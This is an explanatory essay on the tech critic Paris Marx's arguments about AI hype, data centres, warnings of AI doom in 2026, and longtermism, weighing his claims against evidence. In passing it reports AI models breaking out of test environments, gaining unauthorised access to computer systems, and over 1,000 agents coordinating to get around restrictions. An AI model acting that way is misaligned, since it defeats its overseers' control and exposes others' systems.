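# Paris Marx on AI hype, longtermism and warnings of AI doom

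## Who Paris Marx is and what the dispute is about

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. His two books are *Road to Nowhere* (2022), about Silicon Valley's plans for transport, and *Hyperscale* (2026), about the data centres behind the AI boom. He writes from the political left, and much of his recent work is about artificial intelligence.

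Executives and investors promise that AI will soon outdo people at nearly everything. Some of the same executives, along with many researchers, warn that it may escape human control and kill everyone. Marx thinks the promise and the warning both help the companies that build AI by making their products look enormously powerful, and that the warning also distracts the press and lawmakers from the harms AI causes now. His opponents reply that most people who give these warnings believe them and have reasons to.

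The dispute is partly about how capable AI is and how dangerous it could become, which are technical questions. It is also about who gains from talk of danger, which is a question of money and politics. Knowing who gains does not settle the technical questions, because a company can profit from a true warning and a sincere researcher can be wrong.

*AI hype* means exaggerating what AI can do, or will soon do, to win money, customers or political favour. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with a 2014 book of that name. *Existential risk*, also Bostrom's term, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

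Lee Vinsel, a critic who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and so helps to advertise it. If a firm boasts that its software can steer what people want, and a critic replies that such power is terrifying, both have told advertisers that the software works. Vinsel was mainly thinking of academics and journalists, who had nothing to sell. By the autumn of 2026 some writers were using the word more narrowly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of tech, which limits it to the industry's criticism of itself. An accusation of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense requires only showing that the claim is inflated. Jones's sense is harder to prove because it also requires evidence of the speaker's intentions.

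### From transport to technology criticism

Marx started writing about technology in 2015, on a blog called *Radical Urbanist*. In *how i became a tech critic*, he recalls an early attack on the Apple Watch, whose $10,000 Edition model he took as a sign that Apple was profiting from growing inequality. The next year he wrote about how far the gig economy depends on workers' desperation. He still thought then that technology could be "a tool for liberation" and that, although it served the wrong people for now, the public could later seize it for the common good. He has since given up that view and calls himself a Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke the machines their employers were using against them.

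Someone who holds the earlier view wants different owners for the same machines. Marx now doubts many of the machines too, because he thinks companies design them to serve their own interests from the start.

He took a master's degree in urban geography at McGill University, where he researched Silicon Valley's efforts to change how people travel, and launched the podcast in 2020. *Road to Nowhere* grew out of the McGill research. The historian Michael Vann, who interviewed him for New Books Network's *Paris Marx, "Road to Nowhere"*, says the book is about how the car industry met a Silicon Valley convinced of its own virtue in the early twenty-first century. Marx traces many of the worst effects of car dependence to specific policy decisions, which governments often made in the interest of capital. If so, the obvious remedy is better policy, which new gadgets may only delay.

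The Hyperloop is the clearest example. In 2008 California's voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds for a high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco. In August 2013, when the line was expected to cost about $68 billion, Elon Musk published a paper proposing to send passenger capsules through low-pressure tubes instead. He estimated that the trip would take around 35 minutes and the system would cost about $6 billion. Musk did not offer to build it, but newspapers still covered the idea as a serious rival to the train, and several start-ups raised money to develop it. The best known, Hyperloop One, carried two of its employees down a 500-metre test track in 2020 and closed at the end of 2023.

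Marx sees this as worse than a failed invention. He draws on Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, which describes Musk's dislike of the rail plan and his hope that the state would drop it. In an August 2022 essay for *Time*, Marx wrote that Musk's whole aim was to stop the railway. The evidence for that motive is decent, though second-hand, but the evidence that Musk affected the project is weaker. California never cancelled the line, construction began in 2015, and rising costs, slow land purchases and unreliable funding explain much of the delay.

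Still, the case gave Marx a template. A company promises a technical fix for a public problem, journalists and politicians believe it, and a duller political solution, in this case a train, loses support while everyone waits. In the introduction to *Disconnect*, Marx writes of the harmful realities that billionaires hide behind "futures that never arrive". His later writing on AI applies much the same template, with superhuman machines in place of the Hyperloop. The comparison is imperfect because the Hyperloop never carried paying passengers, whereas people use AI systems every day. A critic of AI therefore cannot rest the argument on the product never arriving.

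Marx also offers an explanation for why people accept the promises. According to the notes to the podcast episode *Big Tech’s Bogus Vision for the Future w/ Paris Marx*, governments are partly to blame because their decades of feeble political vision left a vacuum that Silicon Valley filled with its own ideas.

### *Hyperscale* and the argument about data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The industry calls the largest ones "hyperscale", and companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft fill them with many thousands of machines. Marx covered them in 2024 in *Data Vampires*, a limited series of his podcast, and then in a book, *Hyperscale*, which Riverhead Books published in October 2026. In a note to subscribers titled *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, Marx (2026) called it the first book from a major publisher to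 chronicle both the building boom and the backlash.

In *Hyperscale*, Marx argues that technology companies are racing to serve a market of doubtful size because each hopes to gain a monopoly. The race burdens other people, because the chips in data centres need electricity around the clock and many centres cool them by evaporating water, often from the same supply as a nearby town. The notes to Tech Won't Save Us' *Too Much Computer* (2026), in which the writer Ingrid Burrington interviews Marx about the book, describe data centres as "a product of capitalist financialization" rather than inevitable infrastructure. In other words, investors' desire for growth determines how many are built, and there could be far fewer.

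Data centres' demand for electricity is still modest worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. But the load is very uneven, so the global average understates the effect on people who live near them. In Virginia, the Electric Power Research Institute put their share at roughly a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. That concentration helps explain why Marx (2026), in *What’s It Like Inside a Data Center?*, an extract from the book in *The Nation*, went to Northern Virginia to look inside one and found a building that bothers its neighbours.

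Marx presses hardest on climate. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), he said that companies that had wanted a reputation as climate leaders in 2019 and 2020 had thrown their targets "out the window" to pursue generative AI. He added that some firms had turned to building gas plants on site after failing to get a connection to the local grid. This gets a data centre running sooner, but it commits the company to burning fossil fuel and exposes neighbours to the exhaust.

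The companies' own figures support him on the direction of their emissions. Google reported in 2024 that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and Microsoft reported a rise of 29% since 2020. Both pointed to data centres as a major cause. "Out the window" was therefore a fair description of their emissions at that date, but not of their official goals, since both reports still listed climate targets for 2030.

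Opposition to the data centre boom has spread well beyond Marx's usual readers. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, saw New York's passage of a statewide moratorium as a sign that the movement was growing fast in both Republican and Democratic areas. Then in August, Waldman (2026) recounts in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused permits for new sites until regulators could audit the effects on the grid, the water supply and local communities. Abbott had spent years courting the industry, and the previous November he had appeared with Google's chief executive when the company announced a $40 billion investment in the state's data centres.

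Marx takes part in this movement as well as describing it. Marx's *Speaking* lists events in several Canadian cities where he appeared with local data-centre organisers during the book tour. Reviewers noticed this stance. Kirkus called the book "tech and advocacy journalism" and the *Financial Times* called it "polemical", both in otherwise favourable lines that the book's website reprints.

The criticism is left-wing because of the questions Marx asks about any technology: who owns it, who profits and who pays. Opposing data centres is not enough to make it so, since a Texas Republican can oppose them too. Asking these questions about a data centre takes the discussion from a neighbour's complaint about noise to the investors who wanted the building, and then to the case for public control. When the subject is a prediction that AI will end the world, the same questions shift attention from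 the prediction to the person making it, which is useful for finding hidden interests but less useful for finding out whether the prediction is correct.

Much of Marx's argument about data centres would hold even if AI turned out to be as powerful as its makers say, because a town loses the same amount of water whether the chips are used to write spam or to cure cancer. Marx's claim that demand is doubtful does depend on AI falling short, and so does the book's ranking of dangers, which treats an environmental disaster already under way as the greatest threat and "AI overlords" as a spectre.

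### The warnings of September 2026

A month before the book came out, that ranking met a public challenge. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." "Self-improving" refers to the idea that an AI system could do the research that makes its successor more capable, and each successor could do the same, faster than people can check the results. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

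Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. Coxon said researchers see the hazard and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make that decision by themselves.

The reply from inside Anthropic alarmed people more than the resignation did. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Stanciuc also reports that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was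 not clearly on track to get one.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded the figure to 10%, though she also reported Hubinger's view that current risks are low. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than". The number is one informed person's degree of belief. Hubinger did not present it as a measurement, and nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened.

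The Associated Press report contains evidence that this was a warning and evidence that it was an advertisement. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which gave people who feared losing control of AI concrete incidents to cite. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and a man leaving the industry is unlikely to be promoting it, but his denial settles the question only in his own case.

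The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from, and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. But he grants that the alarm was not confined to junior staff. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

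On 23 September, two weeks after the resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council* quotes him and reports the reply from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said that such worries were no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with new global governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on the subject, is quoted calling the dangers "real and imminent" in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report.

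A reader who shares Marx's suspicions would have found much to support them that afternoon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly. He immediately added that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing development. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

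Marx answered two days later with an essay, and in October he criticised the AI bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in response to the alarm. On Democracy Now! he called the idea that AI models might decide within ten years to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a very effective way to distract from the harm generative AI is already doing.

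## Marx's argument that hype and doom both serve AI companies

In his 25 September essay *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) complains that journalists had spent weeks on an imaginary danger while the climate and the prospects for peace got worse. He compares the fear that AI will break free and turn on humanity to the plots of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. People in the tech industry, he writes, have spent more than a decade "slowly deluding themselves" into thinking that such stories are close to coming true. His main argument is that the warnings make AI companies' products "appear far more capable than they are in practice" and shift the debate about regulation from present harms to scenarios that will never happen.

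Marx makes three claims. The first is that AI products are much weaker than their makers say and will not become a threat to humanity. The second is that extinction warnings help AI companies by making their products look powerful. The third is that these warnings distract the press and lawmakers from harms AI does now. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

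### What each claim needs

Marx (2026) had set out his grounds for the capability claim two months earlier in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, an essay for *The Nation*. He borrows the writer Ted Chiang's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids" and says there is no thought or understanding behind the prompt box. He says the system just looks for the parts of its dataset that best match the query, which is why nobody can engineer out its "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. He adds that businesses are cutting their spending on AI because they see no return.

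The technical part of this is wrong. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and a language model uses those weights to compute a reply piece by piece rather than searching its training data for an answer, so it can often answer questions nobody has asked before. Marx also says that OpenAI's researchers admitted in 2025 that hallucinations are a feature of the technology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper he seems to mean, argues that the first stage of training will produce some errors, but that finished systems need not hallucinate, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

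Even if Marx were right about the faults of today's products, those faults would not show that the danger will "never" arrive. A company can oversell its AI in 2026 and still build something dangerous by 2036, and Hubinger's estimate was about the next decade. Marx needs an argument about what future systems cannot do. He also describes the fear as one of chatbots that "gain sentience", which makes it easier to dismiss than it should be. A system could do great damage without feeling anything if it were skilled enough and pursued a goal its operators did not want.

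Marx's claim that warnings of doom benefit AI companies financially is true only if investors, customers or governments hear that a product could kill everyone and conclude that it is worth having. The companies must also gain more from this than they lose by frightening regulators and the public. A company could profit from a reputation for power even if its AI were truly dangerous, so Marx could drop the claim about AI's capabilities and keep this one.

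The distraction claim assumes that attention is scarce, and that the time a committee spends on extinction would otherwise have gone to problems such as sexual deepfakes, not to tax or to nothing at all. Attention could shift in this way even if no company profited from it. But whether the shift is a mistake depends on how large the danger is. If there is a serious chance of catastrophe, lawmakers should spend some time on it, so calling the warnings a distraction already assumes that they are mostly wrong.

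So I would put most of the weight on the capability claim.

Marx's advice to stop wasting time on science fiction is justified only if the danger is negligible. Hinton's case shows this, since he had no company's product to promote. Marx (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, replied that someone can make important contributions to AI without knowing where it is going. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats Hinton's Nobel Prize as proof of his forecast, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

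### Delusion and convenience

Marx's argument allows for the common reply that the people who give these warnings mean them. In the September essay, Marx calls the executives "delusional", which implies that they believe what they say. In Marx's account, their belief is also convenient, which doesn't make it insincere.

Marx could argue that a laboratory finds it easier to raise money, recruit and excuse its haste when its staff believe they are building the most important machine in history. People who find that belief silly tend to work elsewhere, so after some years the laboratory would be full of sincere believers, without anyone there having had to lie.

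Coxon's resignation doesn't contradict this version of the argument, but the argument is also hard to refute, because anyone making it can dismiss a warning as convenient when an executive profits from it and as deluded when a researcher gives up a career over it. A reader has to look at the evidence about AI itself to tell whether the researcher is deluded or has good judgement.

Marx is also inconsistent about motive. In July he wrote of "deceptive narratives" that exist to exaggerate what the products can do, and in October he said that the companies "want us to believe" in the danger. Both phrases suggest a deliberate plan, and to support that he would need evidence of what executives privately think. His September wording requires less evidence and is easier to defend.

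### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The essay's main example of a present harm is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. Marx chose not to name the shooter.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account for signs of possible violent intentions. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed banning the account that month, and that staff considered telling the police but decided against it. About a dozen employees took part in that debate, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited by Fortune (2026). The Standard quotes OpenAI's explanation that the activity had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others".

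The shooter evaded the ban by using a second ChatGPT account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems for catching banned users missed the account, and that the company found it only after police had named the shooter. Drawing on a *Mother Jones* investigation published the day before his essay, Marx writes that the shooter used the account for eight months, up to the morning of the attack, and that the chatbot helped plan the killings.

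On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shooter killed their mother and stepbrother at home. The shooter then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before dying by suicide.

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Later in February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In April, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police before the attack. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

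On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, says the province wants damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The suit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history. By Marx's count, victims and their families have brought dozens of other suits.

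Marx states two disputed claims as fact. He writes that OpenAI's leadership decided not to report the shooter. The province alleges this, but the company has said only that staff considered a referral and decided against it. He also writes that OpenAI "could have stopped it", which may be true but depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. O'Leary's letter supports the narrower claim that, by its present standards, the company should have told the police.

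The case is a powerful example of harm. Eight people died, the product did not need to be superintelligent, and particular people at OpenAI made a decision that a court can examine. It is much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. OpenAI said it stayed silent because of its reporting threshold, which had nothing to do with extinction, and the shooting got the attention of the press, the provincial government and the federal cabinet.

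The case also fits awkwardly with Marx's view that the two kinds of danger have little in common. If Marx is right about the second account, OpenAI could not stop its product from helping someone the company had already banned. People who worry about much stronger systems fear the same inability to control what a model does.

### Three conversations with Timnit Gebru

Others helped shape Marx's argument, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and she has been a guest on Marx's podcast several times.

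The first of these conversations, Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, dates from January 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Marx said the show had not covered AI much and admitted he was "a bit unsure how to think about it". But he remembered earlier booms. Around 2015 people had said that self-driving cars were about to put every driver out of work, and it had not happened. Now technology shares were down, cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed, and the industry needed something new to sell. He expected AI to worsen jobs more than abolish them, as he thought the gig economy had done.

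Gebru said that when people believe a system has a will of its own, they focus on the system instead of the company responsible for building it. Marx agreed, and added that makers could then say they "couldn't have known" what it would do. As an example, Gebru said companies were lobbying to exempt general-purpose models from the European Union's draft AI Act. If they succeeded, OpenAI could advertise a model that seemed able to do anything, tell customers not to use it for risky tasks, and leave them liable when they did.

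This is a better argument than the one about advertising, I think, because it identifies something specific that a company gains.

 It also explains why Marx would later choose Tumbler Ridge, where the important decision was a human one.

In January 2024 Tech Won't Save Us used the distraction claim as the title of an episode, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in November the British government had hosted a summit on AI safety. According to the episode's notes, which link to reporting on OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, Marx and Gebru discussed how AI companies had shaped regulation. The other links suggest what the "real problems" were. They cover OpenAI's attempt to get permission in Britain to train on copyrighted work, and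 Israel's use of AI to increase its targets in Gaza. Marx drew the same contrast more bluntly in one of his newsletters, writing that the scenario to fear was the use of AI on workers and citizens, not "this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us".

The notes to *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era*, a March 2025 episode of Tech Won't Save Us, describe AI as a "geopolitical football" whose big promises were failing to materialise. A month earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In that climate, a company could ask Washington for help by pointing to China, without mentioning extinction. This fits Marx's view that hype adapts to its audience, but it also suggests that AI companies don't need warnings of doom when the politics change.

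In January 2023 Marx was unsure whether the feared scenarios would come about. By September 2026 he was certain they never would, even though the technology had become more capable in the meantime. In 2023, for example, he had pointed to image generators that could not draw hands, a fault that later systems have largely overcome.

### What Marx wants, and the Sanders-Casar bill

Marx wants a halt to the construction of data centres and rules aimed at harms that people can already document. The harms he lists in *The Nation* include chatbots that coach users towards suicide, dependence that cuts people off from their friends, deepfakes made without consent, and damage to culture and to the supply of reliable information. He also prefers ordinary public policy to technical promises in other fields. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, he says that if Altman really wanted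 to add ten years to people's lives, he would look at policies that can do it instead of "sci-fi fantasies".

In the July essay, Marx judges two American politicians by this standard. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on new data centres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. Marx supports it, but he criticizes Sanders for believing the companies' account of their own technology. Sanders had filmed a nine-minute conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and had written that AI would almost certainly be the most transformational technology in history. He had also proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies so that the public could share the wealth, but if Marx is right about AI, there will be much less wealth to share than Sanders expects.

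Marx thinks Ocasio-Cortez listens to the right people. She had warned about "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that heavy chatbot use seems to contribute to, and about the damage a bursting financial bubble could do. She had also worked to give victims of deepfakes legal recourse against the creators.

Sanders then moved further from Marx. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and they unveiled the bill on the 23rd. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main terms:

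- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Advanced AI development must pause until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place.
- The agency would monitor the most advanced systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
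- Individuals who break the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
- The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

The definition sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since a system that merely matched people across many tasks would count.

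Democracy Now! presented its 15 October interview partly as a critique of this bill. Marx attacked the bill's premise that AI could turn on humanity. Truthout republished the interview under a headline that states the alternative, *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026).

Sanders does rely on the industry's own statements. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites company leaders who admit that they do not fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. But the announcement relies on incidents as well as predictions, citing computer break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around their restrictions, and the company took nearly two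 weeks to notice. A critic who wants regulation to follow the evidence has to count these break-ins, because they are harms AI does now.

The bill also counts against Marx's claim that warnings of doom benefit AI companies. The companies have frightened two legislators into proposing to outlaw the product they are racing to build and to imprison anyone who keeps building it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's backers. Marx could answer that the bill poses little threat to the companies, because it has little chance in a Republican Congress and they keep the publicity either way.

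Marx and Sanders are closer on data centres than the quarrel suggests. A pause on advanced AI would remove one of the main reasons for building them so fast, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

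## The case against longtermism and effective altruism

Marx also attacks the moral philosophy behind many of the warnings. *Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. *Longtermism*, which developed within it, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one. Marx thinks both give billionaires a moral excuse for neglecting people who are suffering now.

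### What effective altruists and longtermists believe

Effective altruism began with a concern for poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would muddy their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also give money to save a starving child far away. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. They added to Singer's argument that some charities save many more lives per dollar than others, so donors should find out which. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, told Menhard much the same history in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, and said that longtermism came later, from Nick Bostrom's work.

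In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that future people matter as much as we do, that there could be a vast number of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a trail and a child steps on it, the cut is as bad in a hundred years as it would be tomorrow. Few people would object to that, but problems arise when the argument relies on how many future people there could be. In 2021, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Thomas observe that the recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the future's "astronomical scale".

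### Bostrom's arithmetic

The most quoted example comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). Bostrom leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers, and assumes only that Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. That gives 10^18 years of life, enough for 10^16 people to live a century each.

If the future could hold 10^16 lives, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is worth 100 million lives in expectation, meaning on average over all the ways things might go. If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

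Almost the whole result therefore depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers deny this, since nobody exists to suffer the loss. Greaves and MacAskill partly answer this objection by arguing that some actions could change how well future people live without changing how many there are, for example by preventing a tyranny that would last forever. But that answer doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation, which is about extinction.

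The example also depends on humanity surviving long after the danger has passed. Suppose that other disasters give civilisation a 50% chance of surviving each thousand years. Its expected future is then about 1,400 years, not a billion. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives a century, that is about 14 billion lives, and Bostrom's reduction is worth about 140 of them.

The multiplication itself is also a problem, because anyone who always multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous prize will obey whoever names the biggest prize. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", and longtermists work on it too, because they dislike its implications. In practice, nobody could measure a change of 10^-8 in the risk of extinction, or even be sure that a given project had lowered the risk at all.

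### The excuse for billionaires

Torres appeared on Marx's podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, twice in 2022. The notes to the May episode, *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite w/ Émile P. Torres* (2022), describe longtermism as a framework that billionaires use to justify ignoring humanity's crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonies. MacAskill's book followed, and Elon Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy". In the October episode, *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch* (2022), Marx and Torres discussed the effort to sell these ideas to the public.

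Torres explained the moral argument on a later visit to Tech Won't Save Us, in the December 2023 episode *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. Lifting 1.3 billion people out of poverty would be very good in absolute terms, Torres said, but next to everything the future could hold it is "a molecule in a drop in the ocean". A billionaire who accepts this has an excuse for ignoring the poor and can also believe that building rockets makes him a better person. In Torres's account, Musk already wanted to settle Mars before he noticed an ethical theory that supported doing so.

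Marx's own criticism is more about power. In *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, a *New Statesman* essay, Marx (2022) agrees that politics and business need to look much further ahead, but says that "longtermism and long-term thinking are not the same thing". His best example is MacAskill on climate change. When MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, Marx briefly expects him to call for nationalisation or a state phase-out of fossil fuels, but MacAskill recommends donating to effective charities instead. Marx thinks the rich like the philosophy because they can follow it by giving away some of their money while keeping their power. Torres later made a similar point about charity and redistribution in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023).

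Marx writes that effective altruists want the affluent to keep their fortunes so that they can give some away. He names nobody who has said so, but the movement's finances give the claim some support. *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (Freethought Blogs, 2023) quotes Torres putting effective altruism's committed funding at $46 billion. Most of that was the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt three days before Marx's essay appeared and who was later convicted of fraud by a jury. A movement with so few large donors has reason to be careful about what it says on taxing them, whatever its members privately think.

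Marx is less fair about what longtermists are willing to do. He writes that MacAskill puts trillions of potential people first "even if that means crises, suffering and mass death in the near-term". In his book, MacAskill warns against this reasoning and writes that naive calculations which justify a harmful act by its good consequences are "almost never correct".

Effective altruists have not abandoned the poor, either. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 44% of the money they gave away in 2019 went to global health, and about 10% to risks from AI. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, still directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to things like malaria nets.

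That spending is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's calculation. If a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, anyone who strictly followed the arithmetic should stop buying nets. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, offers two explanations. Large funders spread their money because the best opportunities in any one field run out, and because a healthy, well-educated population is better placed to survive future dangers. Many effective altruists also refuse to follow an argument all the way to a monstrous conclusion, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that they struggle to explain why they stop at one point in an argument rather than another. Torres is right about where the arithmetic leads, but most of the people Torres criticises don't follow it that far.

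### Seven ideologies in one acronym

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, to a family of ideas they call TESCREAL. Torres went through the letters with Marx on the December 2023 episode:

- Transhumanism aims to re-engineer human beings with technology, for example to give them much longer lives.
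- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It was strongly libertarian, and Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky met its other members on its mailing list.
- Singularitarians expect a point after which technology changes too fast to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts it for 2045.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel gave it, looks forward to spreading through space and rebuilding whole galaxies.
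- Rationalism is a community around Yudkowsky's website *LessWrong* that tries to correct errors in human reasoning.
- Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters.

Torres argues that these movements grew out of one another and share many members. The paper also ties them to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. According to the summary in *Whose Safety?* (2026), Gebru and Torres find old eugenic ideas about IQ in the movements, along with a religious pairing of utopia and apocalypse. On this view, fear of the apocalypse makes believers want to build AGI first rather than stop building it.

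Transhumanism has some clear roots in eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But this history cannot settle whether an argument about AI is sound, and a programmer who fears losing control of a machine may have no interest in people's IQs.

Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share but seldom state, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan says a medieval peasant would also notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. It is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to re-engineer humanity or colonise space. In a summary of the *First Monday* paper, Globaia similarly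 cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

Brennan's accusation that Torres rejects technological progress altogether is weaker. Torres did once call for slowing or completely halting innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. But being wrong about innovation wouldn't make Torres wrong about who influenced whom. Marx hasn't asked for an end to innovation.

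### Accelerationists and doomers

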